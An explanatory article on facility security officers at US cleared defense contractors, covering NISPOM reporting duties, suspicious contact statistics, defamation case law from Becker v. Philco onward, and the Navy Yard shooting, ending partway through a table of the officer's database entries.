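# Facility security officers and the duty to report at cleared defense contractors

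## The industrial security program, its officers and the reports they owe

A facility security officer (FSO) is the employee in charge of protecting classified information at a private company that works for the United States government. Every company with access to such information must have one. The company must also report many matters to the government, including a lost document, a stranger who presses an engineer for secrets, an employee's arrest and a change of owner. Employees bring much of this information to the FSO, who often files the report as well. The company pays the FSO's salary, and while some of these reports do it no harm, others put its government business at risk.

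### The program and the facility clearance

These duties fall under the National Industrial Security Program (NISP), through which the government clears private companies to handle classified information and oversees them. The program was meant to cut duplication, since until the early 1990s an estimated 21 federal agencies each set security requirements for their own contractors. A company with several government customers might need different types of safe for documents at the same classification level, according to the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the notice that introduced the present rule. President George H. W. Bush directed the National Security Council in April 1990 to explore a single program, and he created it in January 1993 through *Executive Order 12829* (National Archives, 1993). The order calls for contractors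 to protect classified information to the same standard as the executive branch, and it put the Secretary of Defense in charge of inspecting them and issuing a common operating manual.

On February 24, 2021, that manual became a federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 117, known as the NISPOM rule after the manual's initials. Contractors had six months to adapt. The Department of Defense also added to the rule a government-wide directive on what people with clearances must report about themselves and one another. The rule still applies to companies through their contracts, so a firm that does no classified work has no obligations under it.

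Five agencies share responsibility for the program, among them the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Department of Defense has the most contractors and oversees them through the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). In 2020 DCSA was responsible for about 12,500 cleared entities, including divisions and branch offices as well as headquarters. When the rule requires a report to the "cognizant security agency", a defense contractor sends it to DCSA.

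A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance, the government's finding that it is eligible for access to classified information. A government contracting office or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it and show a legitimate need for access. Section 117.9 of the rule, published in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) as *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, lists the other conditions. The company must exist under US law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of integrity and lawful conduct. It must not be under so much foreign control that a clearance would be against the national interest, though special agreements can sometimes resolve this. It must also fill three security posts with people who hold clearances.

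According to the National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101*, the company has 20 days to submit its papers once DCSA accepts the sponsorship. The papers include an ownership chart, a list of key managers, a certificate of foreign interests and a security agreement, DD Form 441. By signing it, the company agrees to follow the rule and submit to inspection. Either side can end the agreement on 30 days' notice.

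If DCSA invalidates a company's clearance, the company may not bid on or win new classified contracts, and it can continue its existing ones only if the government customer agrees. DCSA can also revoke the clearance of a company that cannot or will not protect classified information. The company must then return all its classified material or dispose of it as DCSA instructs, and work that depends on the material stops because nobody at an uncleared company may have access to it. A contractor that reports its own serious failure is therefore reporting to the agency that can end its classified business.

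### Three posts, sometimes one person

The eCFR's *Procedures*, the text of § 117.7, sets out the three posts. The senior management official (SMO) is the executive with ultimate authority over the facility. The SMO appoints the FSO in writing, must stay fully informed about the facility's classified operations, and remains accountable for them and cannot delegate that accountability. Each year the SMO certifies to DCSA that the company has inspected its security program, briefed its other key managers on the results and corrected any problems it found.

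The rule's paragraph on the FSO is much shorter. It requires only that the FSO "supervise and direct security measures" needed to carry out the rule and complete security training. The eCFR's *Acronyms and Definitions* (§ 117.3) has entries for "escort" and "working hours" but no separate one for the FSO, which it lists only as an acronym and as one of a company's "key management personnel".

The third appointee is the insider threat program senior official, who runs the company's effort to gather and report signs that someone with authorized access might use it to do harm. If the FSO does not also hold this post, the official must give the FSO an integral part in that effort.

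One employee may hold more than one of these posts, depending on the size and complexity of the company's security operations, and § 117.7 does not prohibit one person from holding all three. *I Just Became an FSO* (2022), a guide on ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with clearances, addresses readers who have taken on the role on top of another job and readers who are the company's owner or chief executive. The program allows a contractor to have only one person and one classified contract. In such a firm, the FSO and management are the same person, so no disagreement between them about a report can arise.

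Where the SMO and FSO are different people, the company has more control over the FSO than the government does. The SMO appoints the FSO, who must be an employee of the company and is paid by it. The Department of Energy's *FOCI Facility Clearances and Classified Contract Registration* (2021) describes the FSO as someone who performs security functions "on behalf of his/her employer". The government investigates the candidate for a clearance and decides whether he or she may have access at the level of the company's own clearance, which amounts to a veto over who can serve. A company may temporarily exclude its SMO from classified information while a clearance is pending, but not its FSO or insider threat official, because a cleared employee must always fill those two posts.

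The government has no comparable say over who leaves. The company decides whom to dismiss, as it does with its other employees. The sections on definitions, officials, reports and clearances do not require it to have cause, notify DCSA in advance or get DCSA's consent. The company must report the change afterwards, with the name of the person being replaced and the successor's clearance status, birth date and citizenship, but it does not have to give a reason. By contrast, when an ordinary employee asks to give up access to classified information, the company must report why.

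### What § 117.8 requires

Section 117.8 of the eCFR, *Reporting requirements*, sets out the required reports and groups most of them by recipient. The main ones are listed below by subject.

| Subject | Trigger | Recipient | Timing in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders: espionage, sabotage, terrorism, subversion | Information about actual, probable or possible activity at any company location | Nearest FBI field office, with a copy to DCSA | Promptly and in writing; a phone call may come first |
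| Outsiders: suspicious contacts | An attempt to get unauthorized access to classified information or to the facility, or a sign that a foreign intelligence service is targeting an employee | DCSA | None stated |
| Employees | Adverse information; a death, departure, or change of name or citizenship; a refusal to sign the nondisclosure agreement; a wish to give up access | DCSA | None stated |
| Incidents: loss or compromise | Loss, compromise or suspected compromise of classified information | DCSA, and the head of the government site if the company works on one | Inquiry immediately; first report promptly once the inquiry confirms the incident; final report when the investigation ends |
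| Incidents: cyber | A cyber incident on a system approved for classified work | DCSA, as the Defense Department's security office | Immediately |
| The company itself | A change of ownership, name, address, key managers, foreign ties or storage capability; bankruptcy or closure | DCSA | None stated, except "as soon as possible" when an emergency leaves a site unable to protect its material |
| Prime contractor or subcontractors | Any information that the other company may be unable to protect classified information, or that puts its clearance in doubt | DCSA; a subcontractor also notifies its prime contractor | None stated |

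Section 117.8 sets no deadline in hours or days for any of these reports, although it allows each agency to issue guidance on how quickly contractors must report a loss or compromise to it.

Reports about outsiders do the company the least harm, since someone else is suspected of wrongdoing. The duty to write to the FBI is also the strictest in the section. A contractor that has telephoned the field office must still follow up in writing, whatever the FBI decides to do about the call.

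Contractors must report "adverse information" about cleared employees. Information is adverse if it reflects badly on an employee's integrity or character, or if it suggests that the person may be less able to safeguard classified information, is an insider threat, or has access that may clearly not be in the interest of national security. The contractor must report it even if the employee has left, but must not base a report on rumor or innuendo. According to the rule, a contractor may not be liable for defamation over a report it was required to make. The definition does not exempt managers. The SMO is a cleared employee, so the company that the SMO runs must also report adverse information about the SMO.

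A failure to follow the rule is a security violation if it could reasonably lead to the loss or compromise of classified information. When a contractor learns of a violation involving classified information, it must begin a preliminary inquiry. It owes DCSA an initial report if that inquiry confirms a loss, a compromise or a suspected compromise. The company is therefore the first to judge whether it has anything to report. This is sensible if the inquiry is honest, because DCSA has little use for reports of minor lapses, such as a document mislaid for an hour. But a company that would rather not know could settle the matter internally, and DCSA would see the company's reasoning only if it later came across the case.

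The final report must name the people primarily responsible and list any earlier incidents they were responsible for. It must also describe the corrective action, the discipline and the reasons for the company's conclusion, and indicate whether the person deliberately disregarded the rules, was negligent, or showed a pattern of carelessness. These requirements focus on individual fault, and none covers whether management gave the security staff too little money or time.

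The facts a company must report about itself are mostly ones that are also recorded elsewhere, such as a sale, a new address or a bankruptcy. The opening paragraph of § 117.8 imposes a broader duty to provide "complete information" so that DCSA can judge whether classified information is adequately protected. Read literally, this covers a badly run security program even if nothing has yet gone missing. But the paragraph does not specify what prompts a report or when it is due, and an official who wanted to leave something out could easily argue about what "complete" means. The company's annual self-inspection is similar, in that the written findings stay at the facility until DCSA's next review and the government receives only the SMO's certificate each year.

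The wording is much plainer when a contractor is reporting on another company. A prime contractor must report any information that a subcontractor may be unable to protect classified material, and a subcontractor must do the same about its prime contractor, which is its customer. A later paragraph requires subcontractors to notify their prime contractors of any report they make under this heading. On its face, this means a subcontractor that reports its prime contractor's lapses to DCSA would have to tell the prime contractor that it has done so.

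Contractors must also report government agencies that subject them to duplicate reviews. These reports go to the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that monitors the program.

### What cleared people report about themselves and each other

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2017), which the Department of Defense wrote into the rule in 2021, places duties on nearly every individual with access to classified information, in government or outside it. They must submit an itinerary and get approval before private foreign travel, and must report any unofficial contact with a foreign intelligence service and any close continuing tie to a foreign national. People with Secret access must also report arrests, bankruptcy, debts more than 120 days overdue, treatment for alcohol or drug problems, and applications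 for a foreign passport. People with Top Secret access must report all of these and also marriages, live-in partners, foreign bank accounts, and windfalls of $10,000 or more. Reports are due before the activity starts or as soon as possible afterwards.

They must also report on colleagues. The first reportable sign on the list is "an unwillingness to comply with rules and regulations or to cooperate with security requirements". The others include unexplained wealth, heavy debt, alcohol abuse, illegal drug use, criminal conduct, misuse of government property, mental health problems that could affect the person's ability to protect secrets, and anything else that raises doubts about the person's eligibility.

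The duty to report arose partly from past espionage cases. After several of them, co-workers said they had noticed odd behavior but had not known how to report it or to whom, according to a briefing on the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*. For contractors, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *Industrial Security Letter* (2021) requires each company to have a written procedure for cleared employees to alert the FSO, or a designee, to the conduct of others. The FSO or designee then enters an incident report in the government's personnel security database. Anyone who fails to report can lose eligibility for access, and an FSO who lost it would also lose the post, which requires it.

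### Who owes the duty

Suppose an FSO concludes that a classified file has been compromised, but the SMO disagrees and decides that no report to DCSA is needed. Whose duty to report has not been met?

The duty to report falls mostly on the company. Section 117.8 opens by binding "contractors and their cleared employees", but nearly every paragraph that follows begins by requiring the contractor to report, submit or notify. Under the definitions in § 117.3, "contractor" means the cleared entity, not its employees. Section 117.8 mentions the FSO only once, as the person to whom employees should bring information. An FSO who sends a report to DCSA is fulfilling the company's obligation.

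Section 117.7 seems to require the FSO to see that reports go out, because the FSO must supervise the measures needed to implement the rule, and the rule requires reporting. But a duty to supervise reporting is weaker than a duty to report against orders, and the orders in this example come from the SMO, who has ultimate authority over the facility under the rule. An SMO who suppresses a required report puts the company in breach. That does not mean the FSO must, or may, send the report anyway.

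The better argument for a personal duty rests on the FSO's clearance rather than the office. The opening words of § 117.8 require cleared employees, as well as their employers, to report events that indicate a loss or compromise of classified information. The FSO and the SMO are both cleared employees. An SMO who refuses to report a compromise is arguably unwilling to follow security requirements, and Directive 3 obliges every cleared colleague to report such unwillingness. On this reading, the FSO in the example has to report the SMO. The reporting procedure also suits this reading, since the FSO may be the person who enters such reports in the database.

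This reading has two difficulties. First, under Section 117.8, employees take their information to the FSO, so an FSO who already has the information and has raised it with management may have done everything required of an employee. Second, a good-faith disagreement about whether a file was compromised is hard to describe as unwillingness to comply. The argument is strongest when the SMO concedes the facts but still forbids the report, and a careful executive would not phrase a refusal that way.

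No provision in §§ 117.3, 117.7, 117.8 or 117.9 instructs the FSO to report over management's objection, or forbids the company to dismiss, demote or sideline an FSO who does. An FSO who loses the job over a report has to look to other law for a remedy. The company's clearance is at risk if it fails to protect classified information, and the FSO's own clearance may be at risk if he or she stays silent, but the manager who opposes the report controls the FSO's job.

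### The hotlines

Under § 117.7(j) of the rule, contractor employees can bypass the company and report known or suspected security irregularities to federal agency hotlines "without fear of reprisal". The agencies post the numbers on their websites, and contractors must tell all their personnel that the hotlines exist. An FSO whom management has overruled can use them too.

The same paragraph encourages employees to use the company's own channels and describes the hotline as an alternate means. That order is reasonable for most problems, which the company can fix faster than the government can, but it is less helpful when the problem is the company itself. The promise about reprisal is also limited, because the paragraph describes what the hotlines are for but does not prohibit an employer from retaliating or create a remedy for a caller whose employer does. It also does not require any agency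 to publish how many calls come in or what happens to the callers, so the rule itself produces no evidence on whether the hotlines work.

Inspections provide another chance to report. DCSA carried out more than 4,600 security reviews in fiscal year 2025, according to Collins (2026) in *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight*. During an official review, the company has to make suitable arrangements for private interviews with employees. An FSO could speak freely in one of these interviews if an inspector came at the right time and asked. For an employee of a small firm whose owner is also its FSO and its insider threat official, the hotline and the visiting inspector are the only reporting routes in § 117.7 that do not start with the owner.

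## Suspicious contact reports

Suspicious contact reports are less likely than most other reports required by § 117.8 to put an FSO at odds with management, since the suspect is usually a stranger. DCSA receives about 30,000 of them a year, which suggests that contractors take the duty seriously, although the figure excludes approaches that employees ignored.

### From the inbox to the FBI

Suppose an engineer at a cleared company gets an email from a stranger who offers to pay for an hour's consultation on aircraft sensors. The sender may be a market researcher or work for a foreign intelligence service, and the engineer has no good way to tell. *Suspicious Contacts*, a guide from the Florida Industrial Security Working Group (FISWG), advises employees to contact the FSO at once. They should write down who approached them, what the person wanted, when and where it happened, and why the person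 might have picked them, and they should forward the original messages.

The guide includes practice scenarios, two of which involve résumés. Employees should report a foreign national's application for a job that was advertised as requiring US citizenship or a clearance, but not an application for a job in a foreign country that has no such requirement. They should also report being offered drinks by a very attractive stranger in a foreign bar. They don't need to report an email from a king who asks for help moving a million dollars. Employees who are unsure whether to report a contact should report it.

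Cleared employees must report suspicious contacts, while FISWG only "highly" recommends that uncleared employees do so. This matters for résumés, which often go first to a recruiter who may not hold a clearance. If the recruiter deletes a suspicious résumé instead of reporting it, the FSO cannot forward it.

The FSO may question the engineer further before sending the report to DCSA. Employees can also report suspicious conversations directly to DCSA's counterintelligence representatives (DCSA, 2021). According to the agency's magazine, *Gatekeeper*, contractors' reports go to its counterintelligence special agents, who work directly with companies around the country. Analysts then compare the reports with public information and classified intelligence to work out who is behind an approach and what they want.

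DCSA refers the more promising cases to agencies that can investigate the person or run an operation against them. In 2022 it had liaison officers at the FBI, the Naval Criminal Investigative Service and several other agencies. The company must still report possible espionage separately to the FBI in writing, and DCSA's *Reporting the Threat* extends this duty to activity on the company's unclassified systems.

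### Volume and yield

DCSA director David Cattler told a conference in August 2025 that the agency had received over 32,000 suspicious contact reports "last year" and considered 3,000 to 4,000 of them, or 9 to 13 percent, serious (Joyce 2025, *DCSA Director*). He also said there were 13,000 cleared facilities. That averages about 2.5 reports per facility a year, and one serious report per facility every three or four years.

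About a week later, Matthew Redding, DCSA's assistant director for industrial security, gave different figures, saying that DCSA gets 30,000 suspicious contacts a year and distills them into "4,000 or 5,000 credible reports of enemy activity" (quoted in Vergun, 2025, *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries*). That puts the credible share at 13 to 17 percent.

Neither account explains the difference. Redding may have been rounding a typical year while Cattler described a particular one, which would account for the totals but not for Redding's higher count of reports that mattered. "Credible" may also be a lower bar than "serious". DCSA's annual threat report for fiscal year 2018, *Targeting U.S. Technologies*, lends this some support. It counted only reports in which there was at least an even chance that someone had sought unauthorized access or tried to compromise a cleared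 employee, and found 6,026. If DCSA received about as many reports that year as the 39,000 of 2015, roughly 15 percent met this standard, which is close to Redding's share. But neither official defined his term, so this is a guess.

The same change of definition makes the trend hard to interpret. The Defense Security Service (DSS), as DCSA was known until 2019, counted everything contractors sent in. FedScoop's *Defense firms form counterintelligence units* gives its total for 2014, and DSS's *Targeting U.S. Technologies* gives its total for 2015. HSToday, a homeland security news site, published the total for 2021. The table uses 13,000 facilities throughout.

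| Period | Reports | Reports per facility | What officials drew from them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2014 | 34,213 | 2.6 | 989 possible collectors | FedScoop |
| Fiscal year 2015 | Over 39,000 | 3.0 | 1,020 subjects of operations or investigations | Defense Security Service |
| Fiscal year 2018 | 6,026, after screening | 0.5 | Every report counted had already met the even-chance standard | DCSA |
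| Fiscal year 2021 | Nearly 24,000 | 1.8 | "Thousands" of incidents of concern | HSToday |
| "Last year", as of August 2025 | Over 32,000 | 2.5 | 3,000 to 4,000 serious reports | Joyce |
| A typical year, as of August 2025 | 30,000 | 2.3 | 4,000 to 5,000 credible reports | Vergun |

Excluding 2018, the number of reports fell by more than a third between 2015 and 2021, then recovered about half of the loss. The pandemic may explain part of the low 2021 figure, since DCSA blamed it for problems with reporting and analysis. The changes in the number of reports are not good evidence that foreign interest in American contractors fell and rose with them.

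A "collector" is a person or organization that tries to obtain protected information, often for a foreign government. DSS identified 201 possible collectors in fiscal year 2010 and 657 in 2012, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Biennial Report to Congress on Improving Industrial Security* (2013). By 2015 the number had passed 1,000. The agency's own targets may explain some of this growth, because DSS judged its counterintelligence office by the number of collectors identified per employee and doubled the goal from 1.5 to 3 between 2010 and 2012. The number identified also depends as much on staff as on contractors' reports. Andrew Lochli, who ran DCSA's counterintelligence directorate in 2022, said in *Gatekeeper* that the directorate needed more agents and analysts in the field to meet demand.

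### Methods and targets

DCSA released the latest edition of *Targeting U.S. Technologies* on January 28, 2026, and ClearanceJobs' *Why Your Hiring Process May Be Your Greatest Security Risk* (2026) still described it as the latest in late May. DCSA calls it the 2025 report, but the data are most likely from fiscal year 2024, which ended in September 2024. Earlier editions also ran a year behind; the 2019 edition covered fiscal year 2018.

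Résumés were the most common method, at 28 percent of reported collection attempts, according to DCSA (2026). Another 21 percent were "exploitation of experts", which includes offers of paid consulting like the one to the engineer, and 16 percent involved business dealings such as partnerships and supplier relationships. Email was the first point of contact in 32 percent of incidents. People or organizations in East Asia and the Pacific were responsible for 43 percent of incidents. The technologies most in demand included aeronautic systems and software.

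DCSA described résumés as the method adversaries used most and presented the findings as a shift away from purely technical attacks. ClearanceJobs more carefully called résumés the tactic that industry *reported* most. A résumé is a written record with a name on it, and a foreign applicant for a job limited to US citizens is easy to spot. A friendly conversation at a trade show leaves no document, and the employee may never realize that the other person was trying to gather information. Contractors may therefore report résumés more completely than conversations, in which case 28 percent overstates how much adversaries rely on résumés.

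The shift may also be smaller than it sounds. In May 2015, FedScoop reported, Rich Naylor, a senior cyber adviser at DSS, said that only 14 percent of the previous year's activity against contractors had been purely cyber. Another 70 percent mixed cyber and human methods, often starting with an email or social media message before the main effort moved to a person.

### Arrests and other results

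The best-documented arrest to follow an FSO's report was of an insider, John Rowe, an engineer who had worked in the cleared defense sector for more than 40 years. In April 2017 an FSO at one company judged him to be an insider threat, partly because of his social media posts, and reported him to the agency. An information security officer at a different company also raised concerns. The authorities arrested Rowe in December 2021 for attempted espionage after an FBI sting. According to ClearanceJobs' *FBI Sting Exposes Defense Contractors Espionage* (2021), the arrest probably would not have happened without the two officers.

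The Rowe case shows that a contractor's report can contribute to a prosecution, and that the process can take more than four years. It is weak evidence about suspicious contact reports because the FSO reported a cleared insider, not an approach by a stranger.

The published examples of approaches by outsiders are anonymous. FISWG reprints six that DCSA's counterintelligence office compiled, and none includes an arrest, a prosecution or a disrupted operation. In one, a foreign research center sent a cleared company design schematics to justify a purchase of export-controlled materials. The center at first denied that the product had any military use, but the schematics turned out to belong to a military technology program. In another, a supposed foreign student of aerodynamics asked an employee about an internship and about drone applications, in effect requesting classified information.

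DCSA can apparently trace at least some reports to a result. When it chose the winners of an award, it assessed contractors' reports and other actions that had led to disruptions, prosecutions and convictions, according to Kennedy, writing for Old Dominion University in Virginia. The agency has not published a count of such reports, and the 1,020 subjects in 2015 were people or organizations to look into, not proven spies.

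### Who reports, and why

Facilities averaged 2.5 reports each, but the reports were unevenly spread. FedScoop reported in 2015 that between 15 and 22 percent of cleared industry had filed suspicious contact reports each year since 2009, and that only 6 percent provided reports with counterintelligence value. If these are shares of the 13,114 facilities cleared at the time, about 2,000 to 2,900 facilities reported in a given year, and those reporting in 2014 would have averaged 12 to 17 reports each. DCSA does not appear to have published a newer figure.

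The total may be large because these reports carry little risk for employers. A company that reports a strange résumé loses an applicant it could not have hired for classified work anyway. It admits no failure of its own and may gain credit with the agency that inspects it, which seems unlikely for a company that reports hundreds of its own security violations. DCSA gave Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute a counterintelligence award after a nomination that praised its use of interns to sort through hundreds of suspicious contact reports, according to DVIDS's *DCSA Deputy Director Presents Carnegie Mellon University with Jack Donnelly Excellence Counterintelligence*.

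The low yield also fits this explanation. By the two officials' figures, 83 to 91 percent of reports are neither serious nor credible, and companies should be willing to send in weak reports when reporting is little burden to them. But employees who follow instructions to report anything odd would produce the same pattern, however much of a burden it was to their employer.

Most facilities sent nothing, even though reporting is a small burden. Many of them may have had nothing to send, since a small firm with one classified contract attracts less attention than a maker of fighter aircraft. A lack of staff may also limit reporting, even at employers with every reason to report. By 2015 at least a dozen of the largest contractors had set up formal counterintelligence units, and Lockheed Martin, which started its unit in 2011, had people assigned to each of its business areas. An FSO who is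 also the office manager has less time to train colleagues or follow up on an odd email.

Some suspicious contacts are also riskier to report than a résumé. FISWG describes a foreign firm that cultivated an employee over several months, first asking for help buying uncontrolled components and later adding export-controlled ones. An employee who reports that relationship must also explain the help already given. A company may hesitate to report a foreign customer who asks for more than the export license allows, because it could lose the sale. If contractors report more readily when reporting carries less risk, they should report a larger share of résumés than of approaches made through customers or paid consulting. Résumés are the most frequently reported contacts in DCSA's figures, but they could also rank first because adversaries send more of them.

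Inspection findings provide only limited evidence on whether contractors report suspicious contacts more readily than their own failures. The Defense Department's report to Congress for fiscal years 2011 and 2012 listed the serious failings that inspectors found most often. The list included lost or compromised classified information that the contractor had not reported, but not unreported suspicious contacts. That is what one would expect if contractors hide their own failures and pass on what they learn about strangers. But the list covered only failings that could lead to the loss or compromise of classified information, and inspectors may have put missed contact reports in a lesser category. Inspectors are also much less likely to discover a missed contact report, because a deleted email from a stranger leaves little to notice, whereas a missing classified document can leave a gap in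 the company's records.

DCSA seems to believe that contractors miss many suspicious contacts. With the January 2026 report, it launched a campaign to get employees to file suspicious contact reports "proactively" and urged FSOs and company leaders to update their training.

### The contacts nobody reported

There is no published figure for the number of suspicious contacts that employees received but did not report, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate. The 32,000 reports might represent nine in ten of the approaches that contractors should have reported, or one in ten. A rise from one year to the next could mean more approaches, better training, or a few large companies hiring more counterintelligence staff.

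Even a full count would depend on what qualifies as a contact. Cattler said that one Fortune 100 defense contractor deals with 65,000 phishing attempts a month. That is 780,000 a year, about 24 times the number of suspicious contact reports from all of cleared industry. Some of those emails may come from foreign intelligence services, but a report on each would overwhelm DCSA's analysts.

DCSA could estimate the missing number by sampling. It could send fake résumés and consulting offers to a random set of facilities, much as companies test staff with fake phishing emails, and count how many the facilities report. It could also start with collectors the FBI has identified, find out which contractors they approached, and check how many of those contractors reported them. The second method would miss collectors who were never caught, so it would probably overstate the reporting rate.

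## Adverse information reports, from Becker v. Philco to the Navy Yard shooting

An adverse information report, unlike a report about a stranger's email, can harm someone the company knows. The reported employee may lose a clearance and then a job, and the company may lose a worker it needs for a contract. The employee may also sue. Federal courts considered such a suit in the 1960s, after the electronics company Philco reported two of its employees to the Defense Department.

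### Becker v. Philco

Leo Becker and James Taglia held clearances and needed regular access to classified papers for their jobs at Philco. In the summer of 1962, by their account, a disgruntled former employee accused them of a breach. Philco's security officer investigated and passed the findings to the vice president for industrial relations, who told the two men about the accusation and let them answer it. Philco then reported the matter to the Defense Department, which suspended their clearances until it could decide the case. Without access they could not do their work, and they lost their jobs in January 1963.

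The plaintiffs in *Becker v. Philco Corp* (1964) sued for libel in the Eastern District of Virginia, claiming that Philco had cut the report down from an internal memorandum that, read in full, cleared them. They argued that the trial court first had to establish whether the documents were classified and whether the contract had required Philco to report or the company had done so voluntarily. The judge disagreed and dismissed the suit.

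The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and four nearby states, upheld the dismissal in *Becker v. Philco Corporation* (1967). The three judges assumed that the report was untrue and still ruled for Philco, without dissent.

The judges began with Philco's contract, which required the company to report every loss, compromise or suspected compromise of classified information immediately and gave it no discretion. They read this duty as covering false accusations as well as true ones, "perhaps encompassing even rumors". Federal officials already had an absolute privilege against libel suits over statements made in the course of their duties, because the Supreme Court had concluded in *Barr v. Matteo* in 1959 that the fear of such suits would make them timid. The government had entrusted Philco with its secrets, and the judges said the company and its trusted staff were as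 answerable for them as an official under oath, so they should have an official's immunity when they carried out this duty. The judges also counted in Philco's favor that it had sent the report in confidence and had not published it.

An absolute privilege protects even a speaker who lies on purpose, while a qualified privilege protects only one who speaks without malice. That difference troubled Chief Justice Earl Warren, who dissented along with Justice William O. Douglas when the Supreme Court declined to hear *Becker v. Philco Corporation* (1967). Warren wrote that the issue affected the reputations and livelihoods of "millions of workers". He pointed out that the Secretary of Defense had written the reporting requirement without trying to give contractors any immunity, and that the lower court had added it. Even a public official could recover damages from a private citizen who defamed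 him with actual malice, and Warren could not see why a private company should be free to maliciously defame its own workers.

A qualified privilege would have protected every honest mistake, which is most of what the Fourth Circuit's argument requires. The best reply is that an employee could always allege malice, and the company would then have to defend itself in open court over documents it had promised to keep secret. The Fourth Circuit raised this difficulty when the two men demanded proof that the papers were classified. That is a reason for courts to handle secret evidence carefully, but it does not obviously justify protecting a deliberate lie.

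### Required, requested and volunteered

The NISPOM rule cites *Becker* as the authority for its protection against defamation suits. Philco had reported a suspected compromise of documents, and the rule extends the protection to reports about drinking, debt or mental health. But the eCFR sentence reads as a summary of case law ("*Becker* ... and subsequent cases"), so the extent of the protection depends on those cases.

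The most important of them is the Fourth Circuit's *Mangold v. Analytic Services, Incorporated* (1996). Sanford Mangold, an Air Force colonel, had pressed the contractor Analytic Services (ANSER) to hire a friend of his wife's who lacked the qualifications for the job. When it refused, he cancelled his request for the company's services. One of his subordinates complained, and the Air Force investigated. Three ANSER officers answered the investigators' questions and handed over the messages Mangold had left on the company's answering machine. Mangold and his wife sued ANSER and its executives for $15 million in compensatory and $5 million in punitive damages.

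By then the Supreme Court had narrowed officials' immunity. In *Westfall v. Erwin* (1988), it limited the immunity to cases in which the public benefit outweighs the harm to the individual, and required that the official have exercised discretion. That requirement is hard to reconcile with *Becker*, which rested on Philco's having no discretion. The judges in *Mangold* found a second basis for immunity in the old rule that protects witnesses who testify in court or before a grand jury. They ruled for ANSER, but limited the immunity to what was necessary to protect statements given "in response to queries by government investigators". ANSER had not started the investigation, and nothing suggested that it had volunteered more than the Air Force asked for.

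Judge Blane Michael dissented. He thought the court was "giving away too much" to a contractor that was not required to report anyone. His objection does not apply to *Becker*, which the majority cited with approval, because Philco was required to report.

Other decisions that the Fourth Circuit discussed draw roughly the same line. In *Gulati v. Zuckerman* (1989), a federal trial court in Pennsylvania gave a defense contractor absolute immunity for what it had told the Defense Department about its former president, but refused to protect an unsolicited letter the contractor had sent to the Small Business Administration. In *Bradley v. Computer Sciences Corp.* (1981), a contractor that had criticized a civil servant got only qualified immunity.

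*Mangold* does not directly cover an adverse information report, because the company initiates the report rather than answering an investigator's question. *Becker* protects the report only if it was required. The Fourth Circuit thought Philco's duty might extend to rumors, but the present rule forbids adverse information reports based on rumor, so a court could find that the immunity does not apply to them. An FSO who is unsure whether a story counts as rumor is therefore also unsure whether the company could be sued for reporting it.

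The protection is also narrow because the rule mentions only defamation, and the judges in *Becker* said they were deciding only that a libel suit would fail. An employee who sued for breach of privacy would have a weak case against a company that had obeyed a federal regulation, but neither the rule nor *Becker* bars such a suit.

### What The Experts knew about Aaron Alexis

On September 16, 2013, Aaron Alexis killed twelve people and wounded four others at the Washington Navy Yard, where he was working on classified computers. Police shot him dead. Five and a half weeks earlier, his employer had considered sending the government an adverse information report about him and decided against it. The U.S. Navy's *Report of the Investigation into the Fatal Shooting Incident* (2013) describes how the employer reached that decision, in places hour by hour.

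Alexis was a technician at The Experts, an information technology subcontractor to HP Enterprise Services, which had a contract to run a Navy computer network. He had received a Secret clearance as a sailor in 2008, and it was still valid when The Experts hired him in September 2012 because he had been out of the Navy for less than two years. He resigned that December and returned in July 2013. The FSO had never removed his access from the Joint Personnel Adjudication System (JPAS), then the Defense Department's clearance database, so the company did nothing further about his clearance when he came back.

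On August 4, 2013, Alexis phoned the company's project coordinator from the airport in Norfolk, Virginia, angry at a man who he said was making fun of him. The coordinator spent 20 minutes calming him down and told colleagues about it the next morning. By then Alexis was in Rhode Island to work at the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Newport.

On the evening of August 6, he told the company's travel coordinator that three people had followed him from one hotel to another. He said they were talking about him through the walls and using an ultrasonic machine that kept him awake and pinned him to the bed. He later gave the program manager a similar account. The travel coordinator called his hotel, where the desk clerk read her a log of the disturbances he had caused the night before. The clerk wrote in a note of the call that the coordinator was "very worried & is afraid he can harm others".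 The coordinator later denied saying that he might harm anyone.

Late that night the program manager, her own manager and the FSO agreed on a conference call to send Alexis home to Fort Worth. He said he wanted to stay and work. At 1:12 a.m. the program manager emailed HP Enterprise Services that Alexis was not feeling well and would not finish the job.

The prime contractor's staff soon knew more than was in the email. Alexis spent the rest of the night in the hotel room of an HP supervisor he knew from an earlier assignment in Japan, and asked her whether she could hear the people who were threatening him. She could not hear them. She told the lead supervisor at the site about it twice and later told another colleague, but none of the three informed HP's security officials.

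The police also knew some of this. Navy police who went to his first hotel room on the base found that he had taken his bed apart to look for someone underneath it and had taped a microphone to the ceiling. They judged that he was no threat and did not need immediate care. He told other Navy officers about a chip in his head. The next morning, Newport city police took a complaint from him about the voices and the machine and faxed a copy to the naval station "in the event this person escalates".

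The human resources director at The Experts hired a lawyer and began looking for police records, but asked the police in neighboring Middletown, who had none. On August 9 the director phoned Alexis's mother, who said that her son had been paranoid and that this was not his first episode.

That afternoon the managers responsible for the contract met with the human resources director and the FSO. They considered filing an adverse information report but concluded that what they had learned was based on rumor and innuendo, and that a report might infringe Alexis's right to privacy. They decided that he should rest before his next assignment, which began three days later in Virginia. The week after that, the company sent him back to Newport. He started at the Navy Yard on September 9.

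### What the FSO recorded

The FSO made three entries in the government's systems during those days, and none of them mentioned his behavior.

| When | Entry | What it meant |
|---|---|---|
| August 6, 11:35 p.m. | Cancelled the notice of Alexis's visit to the Newport center | He no longer had a scheduled visit |
| August 7, 11:39 a.m. | "Debrief" | He no longer needed access to classified information |
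| August 9, 2:55 p.m. | "Indoctrination" | He had access again |

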